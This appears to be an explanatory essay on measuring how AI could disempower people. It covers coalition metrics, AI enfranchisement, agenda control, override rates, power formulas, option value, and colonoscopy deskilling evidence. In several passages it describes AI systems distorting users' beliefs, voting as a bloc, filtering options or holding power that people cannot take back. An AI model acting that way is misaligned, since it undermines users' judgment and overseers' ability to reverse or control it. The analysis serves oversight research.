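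Approval also matters because companies use people's preferences to train AI. A *preference model* learns which answers people prefer, and developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to give disempowering answers, and kept the 360 that most often did so in a trial run. They then generated 32 answers to each and selected the ones that a standard preference model scored highest. This made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. The preference model did not favor such answers, as users appear to, but it did not reliably steer Claude away from them either.

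The researchers accept that high approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If people still wanted to defer after careful thought, their approval would be a good guide, and it would be a mistake to call the conversations disempowering. A thumbs up during the conversation cannot show whether they would. Asking the same users some months later what they did and whether they would do it again would be more informative. The researchers also cite two randomised trials of longer-term effects from 2025, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found that sustained conversations with AI had a discernible lasting benefit for people's psychological health or well-being.

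### Counting who can decide

The Claude study examines one person at a time, but groups make many important decisions. Moon and Boudreaux model these with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn members' preferences into decisions. A *coalition* is any set of members, and it is *decisive* if they can settle the outcome by agreeing with each other, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

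Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are human and how many are AI. Suppose a five-seat hospital board decides by majority. Any three members who agree can decide, so the minimal coalitions are the ten possible groups of three.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
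|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same throughout, so the change shows only in who belongs to them. With two AI members, the three humans can still decide anything without an AI vote, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the humans need an AI vote to decide anything, while the AI members can decide everything without them.

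The first AI member removes six all-human coalitions and the third removes only one, but the third matters more. An observer who watched only the total would wrongly be more alarmed by the first.

The count can also understate AI's influence. With two AI members, no all-AI coalition exists. But if both are copies of the same model and always vote together, they need only one human's vote to win. If each of the three humans independently has an even chance of opposing them, all three will do so in one vote out of eight, and the AI members will be on the winning side in the other seven.

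Moon and Boudreaux call giving AI systems a vote *AI enfranchisement*. They also describe two other ways people can lose influence. One is *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If two of the original five humans leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. Every coalition is still human, but the smallest coalition that can decide has shrunk from three people to two.

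*Agenda control* means that AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. Suppose an AI system discards 18 of 20 possible sites for a new clinic, and the board's five human members vote freely between the remaining two. If we count only the votes, all ten minimal coalitions are human. But no group of board members can choose any of the 18 discarded sites. To measure influence properly, an analyst would have to treat the AI system as a participant in the decision. In an interview for RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle pathway, because people would not know about the options they had lost.

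In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consists of one AI system, the system is a dictator in the technical sense used in *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which means the only member of a decisive coalition. But having a single minimal coalition isn't alarming by itself, because five humans who can act only unanimously also have just one, made up of all five. An observer therefore still has to check who belongs to the coalition.

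Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to leave a terminal state that AI controls. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and it would be costly to remove AI from so many decisions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend monitoring the composition of coalitions over time, because each change may not look catastrophic on its own. They also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in areas such as government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure.

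None of the three metrics measures whether decisions are good. If five corrupt humans made the decisions, all ten coalitions would be all-human. Replacing two of them with AI systems that gave patients better care would leave only one all-human coalition. The metrics would correctly show a loss of human influence, but someone who cares only about welfare would need other evidence, such as the hospital's patient outcomes. The metrics also don't show which humans have influence, so three executives would count the same as three patients' representatives.

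### Overrides and planted errors

People can also keep their votes but stop using their judgment. Three board members who always follow an AI system's recommendation still form an all-human coalition. Boudreaux therefore suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions an AI system handles.

A falling override rate is ambiguous by itself. Suppose officials overrode 10% of an AI system's recommendations last year and 2% this year. If the system's error rate also fell from 10% to 2%, the officials may have caught every error in both years. If the error rate stayed at 10%, they are now missing at least four errors in five.

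Krueger's test for "rubber-stamping" could distinguish these cases. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, he suggests sending human overseers examples they should flag, much like the errors planted in the software company's code, and seeing whether they flag them.

A commenter on Krueger's post objects that this test will focus on failures that are easy to anticipate and miss the incentives that make institutions ignore their own reviewers. Suppose reviewers at a benefits agency flag 18 of 20 planted errors. They would score 90%, but claimants would get little protection if managers took months to correct a real error, or refused to correct it for fear of legal liability. A better test would follow each planted case until somebody corrected the decision. It would also need more than 20 cases, because a fall from 16 errors caught out of 20 to 12 could easily be due to chance.

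The Claude study provides some evidence about how readily people accept what AI tells them, although it concerns personal advice, not official review. Users rarely pushed back in conversations with moderate or severe potential, but this is partly because the rating instructions for Opus listed a lack of pushback among the signs of severe reality distortion. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is more useful because it didn't select people for being compliant. Its title reports that people readily followed personal advice from AI.

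### Prediction and self-report

Krueger also suggests that people are less empowered if they are less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour. He contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results, which he thinks is more like curating than creating. Usage figures don't measure this difference, since two people might generate the same number of images even though one knows what she will get and the other keeps trying until she likes something.

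However, people can predict a system perfectly and have no influence over it. If the benefits agency's software refused everyone with irregular earnings, a claimant with irregular earnings would know in advance that they would be refused. An AI system can also be useful because people can't predict it. A doctor who could always guess a diagnostic system's answer would have little reason to consult it. It therefore seems better to test whether people can predict how changing their instructions will change the result, since that is closer to control.

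Self-report is the simplest of Krueger's tests. People know things about their working lives that logs don't record, such as whether they feel able to reject an AI system's suggestion. Asking about influence is better than asking about satisfaction, because people can be pleased with a service and still say that it makes their decisions for them.

Asking people about their own agency fails when they don't know that their judgment has changed. A man whom Claude has convinced that his colleagues are conspiring against him may feel more in control than ever, because he thinks he finally understands what is going on. Even a thoughtful person can find it hard to give a simple answer. Boudreaux says that in many ways his agency has grown with AI, which lets him build apps and simulations he never thought he could. Yet he writes down his ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries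 about accepting whatever it gives him, and he sometimes treats convenience as a warning sign. If a survey asked whether AI had increased his agency, he would answer yes, and his reservations would go unrecorded.

### Formal measures of power

Krueger's remaining suggestion is to use a mathematical definition of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They developed the definition to study whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but it can also describe a person's position:

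POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here *s* is the person's present situation, and R is a possible goal, expressed as a reward for being in each situation. V\* is the total reward she could expect from *s* onwards if she pursued that goal as well as possible. E is the average over many possible goals. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because she has no control over where she starts, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

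Suppose someone can move to any of *n* situations and stay there, and each has a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Her power is the average value of the best of the *n* situations, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). With one option it is 1/2, with two it is 2/3, and with nine it is 0.9. More options give more power, but each extra option adds less than the one before.

This calculation assumes that she knows which option is best. Krueger points out that you wouldn't be particularly empowered if an AI gave you a remote control to the universe and didn't tell you what the buttons did. If the nine options were unlabelled buttons, she would have to choose at random and would get 0.5 on average, the same as if she had no choice, but the formula would still give 0.9. Turner and colleagues also provide a version that does not assume perfect choices, but to apply it to people, a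 researcher would have to find out how well they choose.

Another commenter on Krueger's post makes a similar point about music. Software for editing sound waves directly can produce any sound, while a piano can produce only some. But a piano lets people compose things they could hardly manage with their voice alone, and editing sound waves does not empower them in the same way. A measure that counted only the possible sounds would rank the software above the piano, which is the wrong order for most musicians.

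The result also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues note that even a dead end has maximum power if the only goal considered is to be there. They prove that, in their example, a situation with more options has at least as much power for *most* ways of weighting the goals, which limits the problem but does not remove it. For a real population, somebody would have to make a value judgment about the weights, such as whether the goal of running a country should count as much as the goal of seeing one's grandchildren.

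Measuring one person's power can also miss effects on other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated grid worlds in which an AI assistant helped one user while a bystander was present. Helping the user reduced the bystander's power in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds. The rate depended strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities, not only on the world's layout. Because the simulations are simple, these percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in real life. But real cases are easy to imagine, such as an assistant that books every early appointment at a clinic in case its user wants one. Other patients then have fewer options, and a study of the assistant's users would record only the user's gain.

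## Option value when the direction is uncertain

Someone who can't tell whether growing reliance on AI is good or bad, but expects to find out more, has a reason to prefer forms of reliance that people can later undo. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before anyone has to make it. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s for decisions about forests and wild land, where planners often didn't know whether a project would do more good than harm.

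### Averages and irreversible choices

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs reduces its net benefit in some important cases, so a good policy would restrict the activity somewhat. Arrow and Fisher's conclusion still leaves room for irreversible projects. In a passage quoted in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), they write that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

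Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. Planners who leave a forest standing can still build the road next year, but those who cut it down can't put it back if they learn that it was worth more than the road. Comparing averages ignores the fact that new information is useful only to planners who waited.

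*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) calculates the value of keeping an option open in a partly hypothetical example. A wild relative of corn grows in the Mexican state of Jalisco, and breeders might use it to produce corn that doesn't need replanting every year. In the example, developing the land has expected future benefits of about $3.1 billion, and preserving it only about $0.8 billion. But research might show that the plant is worth much more than expected, and this possibility gives preservation an option value of $328 million. The planner should therefore develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million. A planner who compared only the expected future benefits would develop now if the immediate benefits favoured development at all.

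### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a software company wants to hand all its maintenance work to AI. Delegation gains it £10 million in the first period. In the second, it either gains £100 million because the engineers have moved on to better products, or loses £120 million because nobody can repair a serious fault. The company thinks these two outcomes are equally likely.

If it dismisses its maintenance engineers, it can't take the work back, and the expected value of delegation is

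10 + (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 120) = 0

The company could instead spend 5 to keep some engineers in practice. This would reduce its gain in the first period to 5, but it could take the work back before the second period and neither gain nor lose in that period.

If the company learns the truth in time, it continues in the good case and stops in the bad one. The arrangement is then worth 5 + (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 0) = 55.

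The company might instead receive a signal that is right 80% of the time. After a favourable signal, continuing is worth (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 120) = 56 on average, so the company continues. After an unfavourable one, continuing is worth (0.2 × 100) − (0.8 × 120) = −76, so it stops. The two signals are equally likely, so the arrangement is worth 5 + (0.5 × 56) = 33.

If the company learns nothing, continuing is worth −10 on average, so it stops and keeps the 5 it has already gained.

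| Arrangement | What the company learns in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Makes no difference | 0 |
| Reversible | Nothing | 5 |
| Reversible | A signal that is right 80% of the time | 33 |
| Reversible | The truth | 55 |

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines quasi-option value as the value of keeping the choice open when you will learn something, minus its value when you won't. Here that is 55 − 5 = 50 with full learning and 33 − 5 = 28 with the imperfect signal. The difference between 5 and 0 in the first two rows arises because the second period is bad on average, so being able to avoid it is worth 10, and the company pays 5 for that ability. This difference would exist even if nobody learned anything, so it isn't quasi-option value.

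### Choosing without knowing the direction

The formula in Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper gives the quasi-option value for any probability *p* that the later effect is good. With full learning, it is the smaller of two quantities:

*p* × gain  and  (1 − *p*) × loss

Without further information, the company would continue if continuing looks good on average and stop if it looks bad. Learning more helps by letting it avoid the loss in the first case and keep the gain in the second, so the value of the information is the smaller of the expected gain and the expected loss. In the example, the expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 60, so the information is worth 50. If the company were 90% sure of a good outcome, those figures would be 90 and 12, and the information would be worth 12. Information is worth most when the expected gain and loss are equal, which is also when people find it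 hardest to say whether the change is good or bad.

People who disagree about the direction can still agree on the arrangement. Suppose one director thinks a good outcome is 50% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely. If the company will learn the truth in time, the first director's expected value is 55 for reversible delegation and 0 for irreversible delegation, and the second's is 95 and 88, so both should vote to keep the engineers.

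They might not agree if the company will learn less. The table shows how confident a director can be of a good outcome and still prefer to pay 5 for reversibility.

| What the company learns in time | Prefer reversible delegation if the probability of a good outcome is below |
|---|---|
| The truth | 96% |
| A signal that is right 80% of the time | 78% |
| Nothing | 52% |

With the 80% signal, the optimistic director should vote against paying for the option. An unfavourable signal would lower his confidence only from 90% to about 69%, and he would still want to continue, so he would not expect to use the option.

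An ambiguous reading can therefore justify a reversible arrangement only if more informative evidence will follow. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about environmental decisions, that we gain nothing by delay if nothing can resolve our ignorance. The company would learn nothing from a rising share of AI-written code with a likelihood ratio of 1, however often it updated the chart. It might learn something useful by checking whether reviewers catch planted errors.

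Disagreements about values are harder to fit into this calculation. Suppose everyone accepts the same facts, but one director values the outcome at +100 and another at −120. No later measurement will show which of them was right. Keeping the choice open could still help if experience or argument might change someone's mind, but that kind of learning may take much longer than an experiment.

### Learning by waiting or by use

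The company could also postpone all delegation until the second period and gain nothing in the first. If it learned the truth in the meantime, perhaps from studies of other companies, it would delegate only in the good case, and waiting would be worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. But if it can learn only by using AI itself, it will know no more after waiting than it does now. Delegating would still be worth −10 on average, so the company would never start, and waiting would be worth 0.

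Fisher and Hanemann call learning *dependent* if it requires some development and *independent* otherwise. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies off the California coast, but researchers can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting any of the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is often the more relevant case for environmental decisions. They accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but how much it does so depends on how quickly further development stops adding information.

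Companies probably learn about AI both by watching others and by using it themselves. A company can read about what happened to engineers' skills elsewhere, but it may have to use AI to discover whether its own reviewers can keep up. Learning from others also requires some companies to go first, since there would be no experience to study if they all waited.

The distinction matters most when keeping delegation reversible is expensive. If keeping the engineers in practice cost 15 instead of 5, reversible delegation would be worth 45. The company should then wait if it can learn from others, since waiting is worth 50, but start now if it can learn only by use.

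### The investment version

Businesses face a similar problem when they build a factory or install a computer system. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that with most investments, a firm can't recover the money once it has spent it, but can usually delay spending it to learn more about prices and costs. Dixit and Pindyck developed this into a general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treat an opportunity to invest like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later.

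Traeger shows that Dixit and Pindyck's option value differs from quasi-option value. Theirs is the net value of *postponing*, given that you will learn, while quasi-option value is the value of *learning*, given that you postpone.

One of his examples shows the difference. A project costs £1 now and pays either £4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its average profit is £1. An investor who waits one period learns the payoff first and invests only if it is £4. She makes a profit of £3 half the time, or £1.50 on average, but she gets it later. If she values a pound next period at 90p today, waiting is worth £1.35, and she should wait. At 50p, waiting is worth 75p, and she should invest now.

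The quasi-option value is positive for both investors, at 0.45 for the patient one and 0.25 for the impatient one. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 0.35 for the patient investor but zero for the impatient one. A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't mean that waiting is best, and anyone using it to argue for delay has to compare it with what would be lost by waiting.

In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) applies both theories to AI systems and argues that systems designed to maximise expected value will commit too early to irreversible actions. This is true of a system that makes all its decisions today using averages, but the figure of 55 in the worked example is also an expected value. Fisher and Hanemann explain that an analysis that already accounts for later information doesn't need to add quasi-option value separately.

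### Deploy, pilot or wait

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) builds a model of this kind for a firm deciding when to adopt AI. The firm can *deploy* AI now, paying a large cost it can't recover and earning profits immediately. It can run a *pilot*, which costs less and earns nothing yet but teaches the firm how to use AI in its own work. Or it can *wait*, which costs nothing but teaches it nothing about its own organisation. A firm that pilots or waits sees how good AI has become by the next period before deciding whether to deploy.

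In the model, a firm's earnings from AI in each period equal the importance of the task times the firm's own capability times the quality of the AI. But a system built around today's AI models may benefit from only part of later progress. If replacing the AI model means rebuilding the system, the firm captures little of the improvement. The firm captures more with a modular system, whose parts it can replace separately.

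Tewari illustrates this with invented values. The task has an importance of 1, the firm's capability is 0.8, and AI quality is 1 today and 1.8 on average next period. Deployment costs 2 and raises the firm's capability to 1 next period. It earns 0.8 now. If the deployed system captures 20% of the improvement in AI quality, it earns 1 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 1.16 next period, which is worth 1.10 today after discounting by 5%. The net value of deploying now is 0.8 − 2 + 1.10 = −0.10.

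| Average AI quality next period | Improvement captured by early deployment | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Faster progress can be a reason to commit later. When expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4, the value of deploying a system that captures 20% of the improvement rises by 0.12, while the value of the pilot rises by 0.61. Tewari's break-even formula implies that the system must capture at least 48% of the improvement for deployment to beat the pilot at a quality of 1.8, and at least 73% at 2.4.

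If the firm becomes less certain how good future AI will be, but its average forecast stays the same, piloting and waiting also become more valuable, because the firm can decline to deploy if AI turns out worse than expected. The value of deploying now doesn't change. But a pilot beats waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Lessons about which cases need human judgment, or how to measure the quality of the results, are more likely to stay useful than lessons about one model's interface, which may be useless a year later. If the firm learns mainly from full production, that favours deploying now.

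The model is also a reason not to judge firms by adoption figures. Tewari notes that a firm with many separate pilots may be failing to commit, or it may be building valuable skills. A firm with a large deployment may be ahead, or it may have locked itself into a system that will soon be out of date.

Tewari acknowledges many limits. The model has only two periods and a single measure of AI quality. It assumes that the firm knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot and that modularity is free. It includes competition only as a fixed cost of delay. The values are not estimates from real firms. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software.

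The model's most important limit for judging a transition is that the firm is uncertain only about how useful AI will become. The model assumes that using AI never harms customers or workers and that deployment can't reduce the firm's own capability. If staff stopped understanding the work, deployment might lower capability by 0.2 instead of raising it by 0.2. The value of deploying in the table's second row would then fall from 0.36 to about −0.27, and the pilot would become the best choice. The model can therefore support caution about depending on AI, but only if someone adds the effects of that dependence to it.

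### Collingridge's dilemma

All these calculations assume that information arrives while people can still act on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, questioned this assumption in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In what is called *Collingridge's dilemma*, people can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, companies, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

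For the software company, the dilemma means that its signal improves over the years while the cost of taking the work back rises. Suppose it can review its decision once, with the later effects still worth either 100 or −120. (These figures are also illustrative, and they leave out what delegation gains or costs before the review.)

| Time of review | How often the signal is right | Cost of taking the work back | Expected value |
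|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 60% | 4 | 4 |
| After 4 years | 80% | 20 | 18 |
| After 8 years | 95% | 80 | 4.5 |

After four years, for example, the company continues half the time, which is worth 56 on average, and takes the work back the other half, which costs 20. The expected value is therefore (0.5 × 56) − (0.5 × 20) = 18. The early review is worth little because the signal is poor, and the late review is worth little because acting on the signal is so expensive.

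The dilemma is less severe if people can change either column. The company could learn sooner by testing its engineers every month, or it could keep down the cost of taking the work back. If that cost were still only 20 after eight years, a review then would be worth 34.5, compared with 18 for the best review in the table, so the company should be willing to pay up to 16.5 to hold the cost down. Collingridge favoured decisions whose mistakes people can correct cheaply. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could reverse them if they tried.

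This reply works best when an organisation can exit on its own. A company can keep its engineers in practice, but it can't sustain the profession if universities stop teaching the subject.

### Objections to keeping options open

Delay can cause permanent losses. If a hospital spends two years testing an AI system that would have saved lives, the patients who die in the meantime can't benefit from it later. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. If acting and waiting both close off possibilities, calling one of them "irreversible" doesn't tell us which to choose.

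The best reply is to count the losses on both sides. Under the rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), investors should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting. If competitors' head start reduced the software company's possible gain from 100 to 40, waiting would be worth 20 instead of 50, even if the company could learn everything from others. Reversible delegation would still be worth 55, because the company would start at once. The objection is therefore much stronger against waiting than against reversible use. The hospital could let doctors use the system now while they keep making their own diagnoses, although that might save fewer lives than relying on it fully.

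A more technical objection is that expecting better information doesn't always justify committing less. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that whether it does depends on how present and future choices combine to produce benefits. Fisher and Hanemann prove their result only for all-or-nothing choices, but many decisions about AI concern how much to delegate.

Suppose a benefits agency plans to let caseworkers go as AI takes over. It knows that the AI will handle one of two kinds of claim badly, but not which, and it will need 30 caseworkers trained in that kind. If it expects to find out before the training starts, it can keep 30 people and train them all in the right subject. If it doesn't, it has to keep 60 and train half of them in each. Better information therefore lets the agency make 30 *more* irreversible dismissals. (The numbers are illustrative.)

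In this example, information substitutes for spare staff. An agency that keeps 60 caseworkers doesn't need to know which claims will cause trouble. For the software company, information and flexibility work together, because learning that delegation is harmful helps only if the company can still stop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the expected result holds when the value of information increases with flexibility, and argues that it holds more widely than economists had recognised. Anyone using the argument should therefore check whether the information would be more or less useful to people who had kept their options open.

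Future decision-makers may also use the option badly. The software company's managers might receive clear evidence of harm and continue anyway, because taking the work back would be disruptive and embarrassing, or because they have come to see dependence as normal.

Some evidence suggests that people understand the basic logic. In an investment experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), participants who expected more information took less irreversible positions, as Henry's theory predicts. But they were deciding how much flexibility to keep, whereas managers may have to decide whether to admit a mistake. *Time (in)consistency and real options* (Schosser, 2016) models investors who give too much weight to the present. They use options differently from time-consistent investors only under quite specific conditions, partly because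 they can trade in capital markets, a discipline that public agencies lack.

An option can still be valuable when it is managed badly. If the company learns the truth but its managers ignore bad news half the time, reversible delegation is worth 55 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 120) = 25. They would have to ignore it about 92% of the time before the value fell to zero, the same as never delegating. The company can also make managers less likely to ignore bad news by deciding in advance what would make it stop. Tewari recommends that firms do this for pilots, with one observable condition for full deployment and another for giving up. If nobody would enforce such a rule, a cautious company might do better not to delegate the work.

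Finally, some commitments are valuable because people can't get out of them. Pindyck argues that since irreversible investment is so sensitive to risk, a government that wants to encourage it should consider whether its policies are stable and credible. Keeping every policy under review may deter investment. An AI supplier might likewise offer the software company a discount worth 60 for signing a contract it can't cancel. Irreversible delegation would then be worth 60, compared with 55 for the reversible arrangement, so the company should sign.

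Binding commitments can also protect an option. Few people will spend years learning to maintain software by hand if the company could abolish their jobs next quarter to save the 5 it spends on them. The company may therefore have to guarantee those jobs to keep the option of taking the work back from AI. It should leave open the choices about which it expects to learn most. If it expects to find out within two years how well AI maintains its software, it could sign a short contract with the AI supplier and a long one with the engineers.

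## Measuring whether reliance on AI can be reversed

A hospital may have a legal right to cancel its AI system at a month's notice but have too few people who can do the work without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses this distinction to explain why an "off switch" may not be enough. An organisation can keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The test is therefore whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, not whether they keep "a nominal right to withdraw it".

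Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe how a government could lose the practical ability to reverse its reliance on AI while keeping the right to do so. As it replaces officials with AI, it loses their expertise and sinks money into the new system, and its suppliers gain bargaining power. They call the result "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency can hide the growing dependence. Managers also have little reason to check whether they could manage without a system that works well.

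*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that firms that refuse to use AI fall behind. AI-run operations then set a pace that people can match only with more AI, and people lose the skills they would need to take charge again. In the final stage, which the paper calls "irreversible entanglement", switching off AI would cut off the source of people's livelihoods. The argument is about incentives, and the paper gives no data on how far any society has moved through these stages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats such an outcome as avoidable if organisations keep independent fallback systems, retain human expertise and test their procedures for switching to the fallbacks.

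### Four parts of reversibility

For an organisation to be able to restore human decision-making, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend, it has to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure", which presumably means the bodies and procedures through which people reach decisions together. An organisation could turn the recommendation into four measurements:

1. **Performance without AI.** How much work can the present staff do unaided, and how well?
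2. **Time to restore service.** How long would it take to get back to a stated earlier level?
3. **Cost of stopping or switching.** This includes cancellation fees, retraining, temporary staff and business lost to rivals that keep using AI.
4. **People and institutions able to decide.** Does somebody have the authority to stop the system, the information to know when to do so, and a procedure that works?

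Suppose two hospitals each handle 1,000 scans a week and let AI read 80% of them first. A dashboard of AI use would show no difference between them.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that AI reads first | 80% | 80% |
| Notice needed to cancel the contract | 90 days | 30 days |
| Scans staff could read in the first week without AI | 700 | 300 |
| Known cancers staff find unaided in a test set of 100 | 88 | 76 |
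| Weekly increase in capacity after that | 100 | 20 |
| Weeks with a shortfall | 3 | 35 |
| Unread scans by the end of the shortfall | 600 | 12,600 |
| Cost of going back | £0.5 million | £7 million |
| Who can stop the system | The medical director, who did so in a drill last year | The board, which has no data on unaided performance |

Hospital B can legally leave its contract sooner than Hospital A, but it is in a much worse position to do so. Its shortfall in the first week is a little over twice Hospital A's, but its final backlog is 21 times as large because it recovers so slowly. A test of unaided performance on a single day would miss most of that difference.

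Combining the four parts into one score would be a mistake, because strength in one may not make up for weakness in another. If nobody at Hospital A had the authority to stop the system, its staff's skills would be of little use in a dispute with the supplier.

The measurements also depend on whether other organizations stop using AI at the same time. Hospital A might plan to hire temporary radiologists, which would work if it were the only hospital to stop. If a fault in a widely used system hit every hospital in the same week, they would all be trying to hire the same people. But each would lose less business to rivals, since the rivals would have lost their AI too.

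### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyse the video as they work and mark suspicious areas on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in two periods, the three months or so before the system arrived and the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI arrived, to let doctors get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

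Before AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). This fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a comment quoted by Scimex, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". But the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with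 795 in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, and more than a third of the unaided examinations had no recorded reason.

Detection also fell furthest at the two centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

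In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than without AI in the same months but less than before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate AI's benefits, because using AI on other days has already weakened the skills of doctors in the unaided group. However, we would see the same three figures if AI helped a little and patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

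Even if AI caused the fall, it may not have destroyed any skill. Three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. Attention might return within days of removing AI for good, while a lost skill might take months to relearn. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because the centres kept using AI throughout the second period, so it couldn't measure recovery after AI was removed.

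van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter with the same title as the study, propose a more favourable interpretation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it would need when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters, three of the study's authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials with proper control conditions.

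### Studies that removed AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what happens when AI is withdrawn. It shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas, which need laboratory analysis to confirm.

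Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% after its removal. When the researchers adjusted for differences between individual endoscopists, the rates before AI and after its removal were almost identical. The six experienced endoscopists had rates of 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, with no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement from AI to last, but concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

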